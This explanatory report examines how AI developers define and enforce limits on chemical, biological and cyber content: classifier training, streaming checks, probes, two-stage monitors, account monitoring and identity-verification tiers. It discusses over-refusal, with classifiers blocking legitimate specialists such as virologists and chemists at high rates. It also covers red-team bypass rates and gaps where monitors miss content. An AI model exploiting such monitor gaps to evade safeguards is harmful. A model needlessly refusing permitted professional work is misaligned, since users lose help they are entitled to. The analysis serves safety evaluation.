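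The published constitution covers chemical weapons. It restricts any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising a Schedule 1 chemical, the category that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. This is close to a step-level definition, because each entry pairs a material with an operation. But the operations are whole stages rather than single steps, and the restricted list sets no level of detail. The permitted list sets a rough threshold by allowing very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. A historian could therefore get a general overview of a chemical weapons programme. A toxicologist could ask how doctors treat organophosphate poisoning, because treatment involves none of the four restricted activities.

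The permitted list is much longer. It includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and fireworks, but also counterfeiting money and creating phishing scams. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with counterfeiting or phishing, but other safeguards deal with them, and listing them as permitted trains this classifier to flag chemical weapons rather than wrongdoing in general. Sharma and colleagues also got better results when they trained the classifier from a model that had not yet had safety training. They attribute this to safety training giving a model a broader definition of harm, which classifier training then has to undo.

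Adding examples from the permitted list also made the classifier better at catching prohibited content. Its robustness improved by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of it.

The finished classifier receives the conversation, in some versions with a short description of the task, and applies what it learned from the training examples without referring to the constitution. In practice, the meaning of a vague rule therefore depends on whichever examples a model generated for it. For the clinician's orthopoxvirus test, where an exception for lab results overlaps with a block on virology, the outcome depends on how such cases are labelled in the training examples. A developer can resolve the overlap by adding more examples of such cases.

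### Checking an answer before it is finished

Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so a check on answers has to work from an incomplete text. Let p_k be the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate exceeds a threshold θ. For an answer of n tokens, the classifier's verdict is therefore

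C(a) = 1 if the largest of p_1, …, p_n is greater than θ.

One high estimate is enough, because the system can't take back a decision to stop.

This arrangement should suit a step-level rule well. A historian could receive an overview of a weapons programme and lose only the paragraph in which the model began to explain a production method. Training the classifier is difficult, however, because two answers can open with the same harmless paragraph and only one go on to a hazardous protocol. If every token carries the label of the whole answer, and the two kinds of answer are equally common, the best estimate for the shared paragraph is 0.5. The classifier then learns to give higher scores to introductions to certain subjects, as a topic rule would.

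*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with a different training objective for a probe, a very simple classifier that works from the guarded model's activations. The objective weights the penalty at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score for harm, averaged over 16 tokens. It barely penalizes a low score on the harmless opening of an answer that later becomes hazardous, but heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless answer. The averaging stops a single alarming word from triggering a block.

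The system also has to act on the classifier's verdict in time. During Anthropic's first large trial, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. OpenAI warns of a similar leak in ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and uses other tools. According to its July 2025 system card, users may briefly see disallowed material in a summary of the model's reasoning before a check blocks the final answer.

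### Costs of the first version and its successor

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, whose results are easily confused. 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of the prototype, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

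The improved version, which used the chemical-weapons rules, increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter post for general readers, describes the increase in refusals as not statistically significant. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The post also reports a week-long public trial with chemical-weapons questions, in which one entrant found a universal jailbreak.

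The scope of the rules considerably affects refusal rates. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but a developer who quotes a refusal rate without the definition behind it leaves out much of what explains the rate.

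Cunningham and colleagues made two main changes. They replaced separate checks on requests and answers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates an answer together with the question. An answer such as "use twice as much" could refer to a cake or a nerve agent, depending on the question. They also put the probe first, so that the larger classifier runs only on the exchanges the probe flags, about 5.5% of traffic. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's.

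A paper published in January 2026 compares four systems. It counts a bypass as serious if a single technique gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. In December 2025, the complete system ran alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests.

| System | Cost of the safeguard (previous generation = 100) | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
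|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, without probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the classifiers now need less extra computing, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1%. It also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those figures come from systems that had different rules and guarded different models. The fairer comparison in the table shows a drop of about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. The announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure in the paper covers all refused queries, including any that deserved refusal.

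The evidence that the final system is more robust than the previous generation is weaker than the bypass rates suggest. Testers found 13 serious bypasses of the previous generation in 695,000 attempts and one of the final system in 198,000. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the final system would still occur about one time in seven. The lack of a universal jailbreak is more reassuring. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, whereas four of the bypasses of the previous generation had got it to answer every question.

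### Error rates on all traffic and within a profession

Most chatbot users never ask about chemistry, so a refusal rate for all traffic mainly measures how the classifier treats people it was unlikely to block. Sharma and colleagues also tested their improved classifiers on 1,000 chemistry-related conversations. The classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to those the model itself refused, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder questions for specialists.

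GPQA consists of test questions, so its figure doesn't show what share of a chemist's daily requests the system would block. But the classifier clearly made more mistakes as the chemistry became more advanced. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limited understanding of technical content, and found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer such questions while catching as many attacks. A better classifier can reduce these detection errors, but it would not help a researcher whose work the rule restricts on purpose.

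The relation between the two rates is simple. Let w be the share of traffic that comes from specialists, r_s the rate at which the system blocks them and r_o the rate for everyone else. The overall rate is

r = w × r_s + (1 − w) × r_o.

In an invented example, a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 come from virologists. The classifier blocks 400 of the virologists' requests and 100 of the others. The developer can truthfully report that the classifier blocks 0.05% of requests, even though it blocks 40% of those from virologists.

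The block rate for specialists, r_s, can't exceed r / w, where r is the overall block rate and w is the specialists' share of traffic. A virologist therefore needs both r and w to calculate the limit. With an overall rate of 0.05%, specialists who make up 1% of traffic face a block rate of at most 5%. If they make up 0.1%, the limit is 50%, and if they make up 0.05% or less, the classifier could be blocking every request they send.

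Specialists also make repeated requests. If blocks were independent, someone who sends ten requests a day would have about a 29% chance of at least one block that day at a block rate of 3.4%, and about a 95% chance at a block rate of 26%.

Specialists may have gained less from the 2026 system than its overall block rate implies. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and the probe contributes more than half of the final score. A useful report would give the block rate for each profession, or at least each field.

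### The safety margin

Anthropic also deliberately blocks some harmless requests. For Fable 5, it set a much wider safety margin in cybersecurity than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin makes the company more confident that it catches every harmful request. It is also a buffer against jailbreaks, because one that only slightly changes the classifier's verdict may only get the attacker an answer to a request within the margin, which is probably harmless. In June, Anthropic classified all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as this minor kind.

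The earlier threshold, t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), implies a margin. If a miss does as much harm as nine needless blocks, the system should withhold anything with more than a 10% chance of being hazardous. If a miss does as much harm as 999 needless blocks, the threshold is 0.1%, and the margin includes nearly everything that resembles a hazardous request.

What resembles a hazardous request is mostly other requests on the same subject. Suppose a classifier for a step-level rule gives these invented scores to four troubleshooting questions:

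- 0.90 for a listed fault in a dangerous virus
- 0.40 for ordinary contamination in the same virus
- 0.15 for ordinary contamination in a harmless relative
- 0.01 for ordinary contamination in a brewery.

With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks only the listed fault, as intended. With a threshold of 0.1, it also blocks both questions about contaminated virus cultures but still answers the brewer. The brewer and the owner of the harmless virus want much the same advice, so in these borderline cases the system is applying the step rule by topic.

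The developer can narrow the margin by raising the threshold, which lets more hazardous requests through, or by improving the classifier. If an improved classifier scored the harmless related question at 0.02, that question would pass with the threshold unchanged.

### Changing the definition by retraining the classifier

A developer can change a removal scope without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it revised Fable 5's biology rules in August 2026. After rewriting the constitution, Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on it. Sharma and colleagues recommend the same technique for reducing false positives, in which the developer adds wrongly blocked subjects to the permitted list and retrains the classifier.

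Anthropic changed the rule, R(x), and then trained C(x) to match it. Fable 5 didn't need to forget or relearn any biology. Anthropic's illustration of the change shows the boundary moving from deep inside harmless biology towards the dual-use region.

With data filtering, the same revision would have required a new forget set and a new model. A classifier can also be made stricter quickly. Within three weeks of the US export control order, Anthropic had a classifier ready that blocked Amazon's bypass. This speed is the main practical advantage of a classifier, but it also means a virologist can't assume the model will answer the same questions it did last month.

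### A topic screen followed by a judge of content

A reasoning model would apply a step-level rule better than a small classifier, but running it on all traffic is expensive. OpenAI's 2025 system card describes a cheaper arrangement, in which a fast classifier flags any message, tool call or answer related to biology. A slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged content to a category in OpenAI's biological threat taxonomy and determines whether the user may see it.

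The taxonomy has three main categories:

- **Weaponisation** is help associated with real weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- **High-risk dual use** is any help that adds meaningfully to someone's ability to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent.
- **Low-risk dual use** is general explanation that wouldn't directly enable anyone to carry out an experiment.

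The system is meant to block both weaponisation and the high-risk category, although OpenAI acknowledges that the high-risk category includes work on vaccines and medicines. A student's question about how viruses replicate is low-risk, while a vaccine developer's request for detailed help with an unusual growth problem is high-risk. So the screen applies a definition by topic, and the reasoning model applies something close to a definition by procedural step, with a broad list of steps.

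OpenAI reports recall and precision for each stage. Recall is the share of target content that a check flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that is target content.

| Stage | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic screen | Biology, in data resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation or high-risk dual use, in difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

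The topic screen's low precision does little harm. About a quarter of the messages it flags aren't about biology, but the reasoning monitor can clear them, so these errors only waste computing time. Misses are more serious because nothing later in this chain can correct them, so OpenAI chose a threshold that gave the screen at least 95% recall.

The two stages block an answer only if both flag it. If the screen flags hazardous answers as often as it flags biology in general, the pair catches about 0.960 × 0.838, or 80%, of hazardous answers as difficult as those in the monitor's test. That test deliberately included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases that biologists labelled by hand, so the monitor probably does better on ordinary traffic.

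The model is also trained to respond safely, which adds another layer. It gave a safe response to 87.9% of challenging prompts from specialist testers, and if all the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of such prompts would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. The real figure is probably higher, since a prompt that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the next.

About 35% of what the monitor flagged in the test was acceptable. This percentage can't be applied to real use, because precision depends on how common hazardous content is. Nearly all ordinary biology questions are harmless, so a monitor that is equally good at telling hazardous content from harmless content could be wrong in a much larger share of its blocks.

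A topic screen also limits what the reasoning model can consider. A message about choosing a target or keeping a plan secret, both tasks that Ackerman and colleagues list, may contain no biology and so never reach the model. Anthropic's 2026 system avoids this gap because its probe checks for signs of harmful content on any subject. The system refused fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe passed on.

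OpenAI has kept the two-stage design. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, describes a fast screen for biology and cybersecurity followed by a trained safety reasoner. It also describes new classifiers that read the model's activations and pause an answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. Pausing is a sensible improvement on stopping immediately, because a brief false alarm delays the answer slightly instead of cutting it off.

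### Monitoring an account over time

In its 2025 threat model, OpenAI assumes that someone who wants to cause serious biological harm would have to question the AI model persistently for weeks or months. This activity can't be judged from one request, but it leaves a record. Automated systems scan conversations with ChatGPT agent, experts in biological threats review some of them, and OpenAI bans users who appear to be working on a weapon. It also looks for banned users who return under other accounts.

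OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from people it had hired to attack the system. All the active attackers ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. Because the test covered only intensive attacks over two days, it doesn't show how the process would treat an honest virologist or an attacker who sends one careful question a week.

Later systems use an account's history to adjust answers as well as to decide on bans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations, although the tests it reports concern self-harm and violence. OpenAI also trained Astra, its most capable widely released model, to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Evidence of a user's purpose then changes how much detail that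 user can get, so a wrongly flagged virologist gets less help with every later question.

Account records can reveal what a content check misses. They did so in three of Anthropic's five biology cases from September 2026, but they didn't establish what the research was for.

### What stays in the model

A classifier is a separate program, so it isn't included in the weights that people download. A company that hosts an open model can add one, but people who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. For open weights, the main alternative is to filter the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Even when a developer keeps the weights private, an operator can switch a classifier off, and a skilled attacker can sometimes evade it.

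Blocking an answer or training a model to refuse does not remove the underlying knowledge from the model. OpenAI's Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting and unwritten know-how, but it declined to answer many of them fully, so OpenAI also counts every such response as correct. This raises the score to 90%, which OpenAI uses as a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect be using Mythos 5.

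## Rules that combine subject, step and verified identity

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, and Anthropic applies different safeguards to different people. Its cybersecurity rule is the most fully published example. The rule draws on the definitions by topic, intent and procedural step, and adds a check of the user's identity.

### Prohibited use and high-risk dual use

*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an Anthropic help page from July 2026, describes two categories of activity that the company's classifiers block by default. "Prohibited use" covers activities that are almost always malicious and have little or no defensive value, such as stealing data in bulk or writing ransomware. "High risk dual use" covers activities that defenders also need, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive security tools. Professionals can apply to have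 the dual-use activities unblocked, but not the prohibited ones.

Let P be the list of prohibited activities and D the list of dual-use ones. Let V(u, k) = 1 if Anthropic has approved asker u for activity k. The rule is then

Withhold = 1 if k is in P, or if k is in D and V(u, k) = 0.

The asker's identity makes no difference for an activity in P, but for one in D the verdict depends on both the activity and the person. Subject also matters because an approval applies to one field, so a verified penetration tester who asks about virology faces the same biology safeguards as everyone else.

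The line between P and D depends on how often honest people need an activity, a measure similar to the base rate that Linder and colleagues propose. Some honest people need activities in P, for example to test whether a company's backups would survive ransomware. Refusing a verified tester is a false positive, but such cases are probably rare.

The terms of October 2026 list some of what stays forbidden for everyone. The list includes techniques (such as denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working), effects (such as physical damage) and aims (such as extortion). A model can't always recognise an aim from code, because encrypting a disk is the same operation in a backup tool and in a ransom attack. The list also includes any request with stated malicious intent, which is an intent-level rule much like OpenAI's exception for users who clearly state a wish to cause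 harm.

### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic grants the exceptions through its Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access until October. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email of 2 September, Anthropic told an approved applicant that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks) and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward) by default. The approval covered one account, and a team with several would have to apply for each.

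Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, replaces the single level with three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
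| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The tiers require more evidence for more dangerous procedural steps. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, which Anthropic checks through a company called Persona. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

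A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or a recognised testing accreditation. A firm with neither can still qualify if its business registration is at least a year old and it has at least two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and the US government helps review every application.

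Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own code and systems. A security firm that serves clients needs separate permission, usually for a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer a model towards harm, which is much harder for someone who receives only a patch or an alert. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws, lets people benefit from Mythos without being able to prompt it, so the product's design achieves part of what a step-level rule would.

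Applicants can also fail for reasons unrelated to their skill or honesty. Under another October version of Anthropic's terms, an organisation may be ineligible if its main business isn't defence or if Anthropic can't confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers the laws where the organisation operates, and the risk that someone diverts the capability or forces the organisation to share it. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

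These criteria, unlike a passport check, address doubts about an institution, such as those in Anthropic's five biology cases. But they leave Anthropic much discretion, so a company with some police customers could hardly predict the outcome.

### The programmes for life scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does for biology roughly what the cyber programme does for computer security. Because Fable models still block professional biology, Anthropic said in August that biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to its Opus models for now. The new programme, developed with the US government, gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. All other safeguards stay in place.

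The programme had only its first participants when Anthropic announced it in September, and Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described the programme as invite-only. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later model, invites life science researchers to apply. Neither the announcement nor the product page gives the admission criteria or specifies which biological steps remain blocked. The security argument for keeping the list of blocked steps private applies much less to the admission criteria. Without the criteria, a university laboratory can't tell whether it is worth applying.

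OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page current in June 2026, describes a similar approach. The programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They apply through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks.

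For approved institutions, OpenAI in effect raises τ(k), the step-level rule's threshold for detail, when step k is dual-use but not when it belongs to weaponisation. Honest institutions hardly ever need help with weaponisation steps, so they lose little from the remaining block, provided the system can distinguish the two categories.

### Why identity is better evidence than a stated purpose

Verification replaces a guess about the user's purpose, which is hard to judge from text alone, with facts that someone can check. Any attacker can type "I'm a penetration tester", but few can produce a CVE credit and a company that has been registered for a year. Honest users also no longer have to mention an authorisation in the prompt. Doing so seems to have made models more suspicious in the experiments by Campbell and colleagues.

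A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose again that one asker in 1,000 means harm, and that 30% of honest askers but only 1% of harmful ones can pass the check. The share of verified users who mean harm is then

q = (0.001 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.3) ≈ 0.003%,

or about one in 30,000. Refusing all the verified users would be worthwhile only if a miss did about 30,000 times as much harm as a needless block.

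The result depends almost entirely on how hard it is for a harmful asker to pass. If 30% of harmful askers could pass, the same rate as for honest askers, the share would return to one in 1,000 and verification would have achieved nothing. A lone amateur will usually fail the check, but a state weapons programme employs real scientists at real institutes, so it may well pass unless the developer also judges the institution. Verification is therefore weakest against well-resourced attackers, the group that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help if it had no safeguards.

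In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a red-team practitioner compares the cyber programme to the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank identifies its customers, learns their normal activity and watches the riskier ones more closely. The comparison works for monitoring, but a bank can also freeze an account before the money leaves and sometimes recover a payment, whereas a developer cannot take back a protocol that someone has already read.

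### Misuse by approved users and stolen accounts

The most serious objection to these rules is that an approved person can still do harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the credentials that a verification programme checks for.

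Anthropic replies that approval changes only some of the safeguards. It still prohibits the worst activities in every tier, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. Red Team and Specialized applicants must attest that they run background checks. Anthropic also requires data retention by default to monitor for misuse. These measures are a reasonable response to gradual misuse that leaves evidence, but they do little about a single hazardous answer.

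The monitoring also has a gap. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep it in the cyber programme for internal work. Anthropic's planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own cloud. By default, the customer will carry out any human review. This should work when a single employee misuses the model, but if the institution itself is responsible, it would be reviewing its own conduct.

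Stolen credentials are easier to deal with. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, and API keys (the codes that let software use a model) must expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing these keys in this tier and require phishing-resistant authentication. The higher tiers already have stricter requirements, including company-controlled devices.

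Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for some of these controls, though its console keeps a workspace inactive until the settings it can check are correct. Anthropic also doesn't verify every user, which is a more basic weakness. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to everyone in the organisation, so one administrator's successful application also unblocks colleagues Anthropic has never checked. Red Team Access is tighter because only members of the team named in the application can use it.

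### Independent, student and foreign researchers

Individuals can get only Defense Access. It lets a freelance penetration tester analyse malware but not develop exploits, which may be a large part of the job. Someone who works alone could form a company and apply with a recent CVE credit in the company's name. Without that credit or another recognised proof, the company would need at least two certified testers. This requirement makes size evidence of trustworthiness, but a firm of two isn't obviously safer than a firm of one.

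Users who reach Claude through another company's software may have fewer options. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user asks for access and learns that Cursor offers it to Enterprise teams but not on individual plans. Anthropic's own programme accepts individuals for Defense Access, so this user might get it by paying Anthropic directly.

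Students have no separate way to apply. A university can apply as an organisation, and a student with a paid plan and a photo ID can apply individually for Defense Access, which would cover much of the work in the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied. In biology, OpenAI admits only selected institutions, so a student at a university without a service agreement can't apply at all.

Access for researchers outside the United States also depends on their field. Anthropic's published cyber terms aren't limited to US organisations, and Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme that gave Mythos to organisations securing critical software, expanded in 2026 to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Mythos 5.1, the model behind the life sciences programme, was at first available only to US organisations. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more partners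 at home and abroad. Until more are admitted, a vaccine laboratory in another country may have to use a weaker model for reasons unrelated to its work.

Some companies in the cyber programme complain instead that criminals never had to apply for access. SecurityBrief quotes Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode, who says attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". This is a good reason to approve defenders quickly, but dropping verification would also give the strongest models to criminals who now make do with others. Lambert was also promoting his company's verified access, so he has an interest in describing it as valuable.

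### Approval rates and remaining blocks

Anthropic's published terms give neither an approval rate nor a figure for how often approved users still run into blocks. In July, the company said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. The October terms repeat the warning about blocks and add that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

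Individual accounts are more favourable but prove little. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. The account suggests that early approvals went to people with public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or conference talks. If so, a competent defender whose work for a hospital is confidential would look less trustworthy than a regular conference speaker.

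An approval rate alone would not show how well verification works for honest specialists, because some never apply and classifiers may still block requests from those who are approved. Suppose that 60% of specialists apply, the developer approves 80% of those, and the classifiers block 10% of the permitted requests from approved users. If all specialists send the same number of permitted dual-use requests, about 43% of those requests (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9) get through, even though the approval rate is 80%.

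### The incident responder's question

Suppose the incident responder has no verified access and asks Fable 5.1 what a captured malware sample does. Anthropic lets everyone triage security alerts, but warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. If they do, the system passes the request to an Opus model. Opus has its own cyber safeguards, so the responder may get an answer from a weaker model or no answer.

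Defense Access permits the same request because malware analysis is on that tier's list. The block remains until an administrator at the responder's company assigns the access to the right workspace. The responder can then ask Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 and should get a full analysis, though an occasional false positive may still block the request.

The responder's next question may fall under a different part of the rule. Checking whether the flaw the intruder used is real still counts as defence, but developing a new exploit for it requires Red Team Access. No tier would allow the responder to use that exploit for extortion.

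Many incident responders work for outside firms that companies call in after a break-in. These firms need approval for their managed service as well as for a tier, and Anthropic aims to decide on managed services in about a week. Even the two-day target for Defense Access is too long when an intruder is already in the network, so verification helps only firms that applied beforehand.

The answer to the original question would help an attacker little, so blocking an unverified responder is a definition error. Verification corrects the error only for responders who go through it, whereas allowing everyone to analyse malware would correct it for every responder.

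### The vaccine developer's question

A vaccine developer without verified access asks Fable 5.1 why an attenuated virus is growing poorly. The classifier detects virology, and the request goes to Opus 5. This would happen even if the developer belonged to the cyber programme. Opus 5 may give a useful answer, but the developer loses the stronger model when an unusual problem needs it.

In the Life Sciences Verification Program, the developer can ask Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards are meant to allow professional research. The model should give ordinary advice on growing a weakened vaccine strain. The published terms don't settle whether it would also explain a fault specific to a very dangerous virus.

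OpenAI would give an ordinary user general advice, but its reasoning monitor could classify specific help with growing the virus as high-risk dual use and block it. An approved institution could get that help, but a request connected with weapons work should still be blocked.

A better list of steps can replace verification for the responder's question, but not always for the vaccine developer's, because an attacker may need the same advice. Verification lets the model's developer answer only the vaccine developer, but the model's developer must then rely on the laboratory to keep the answer from reaching an attacker.
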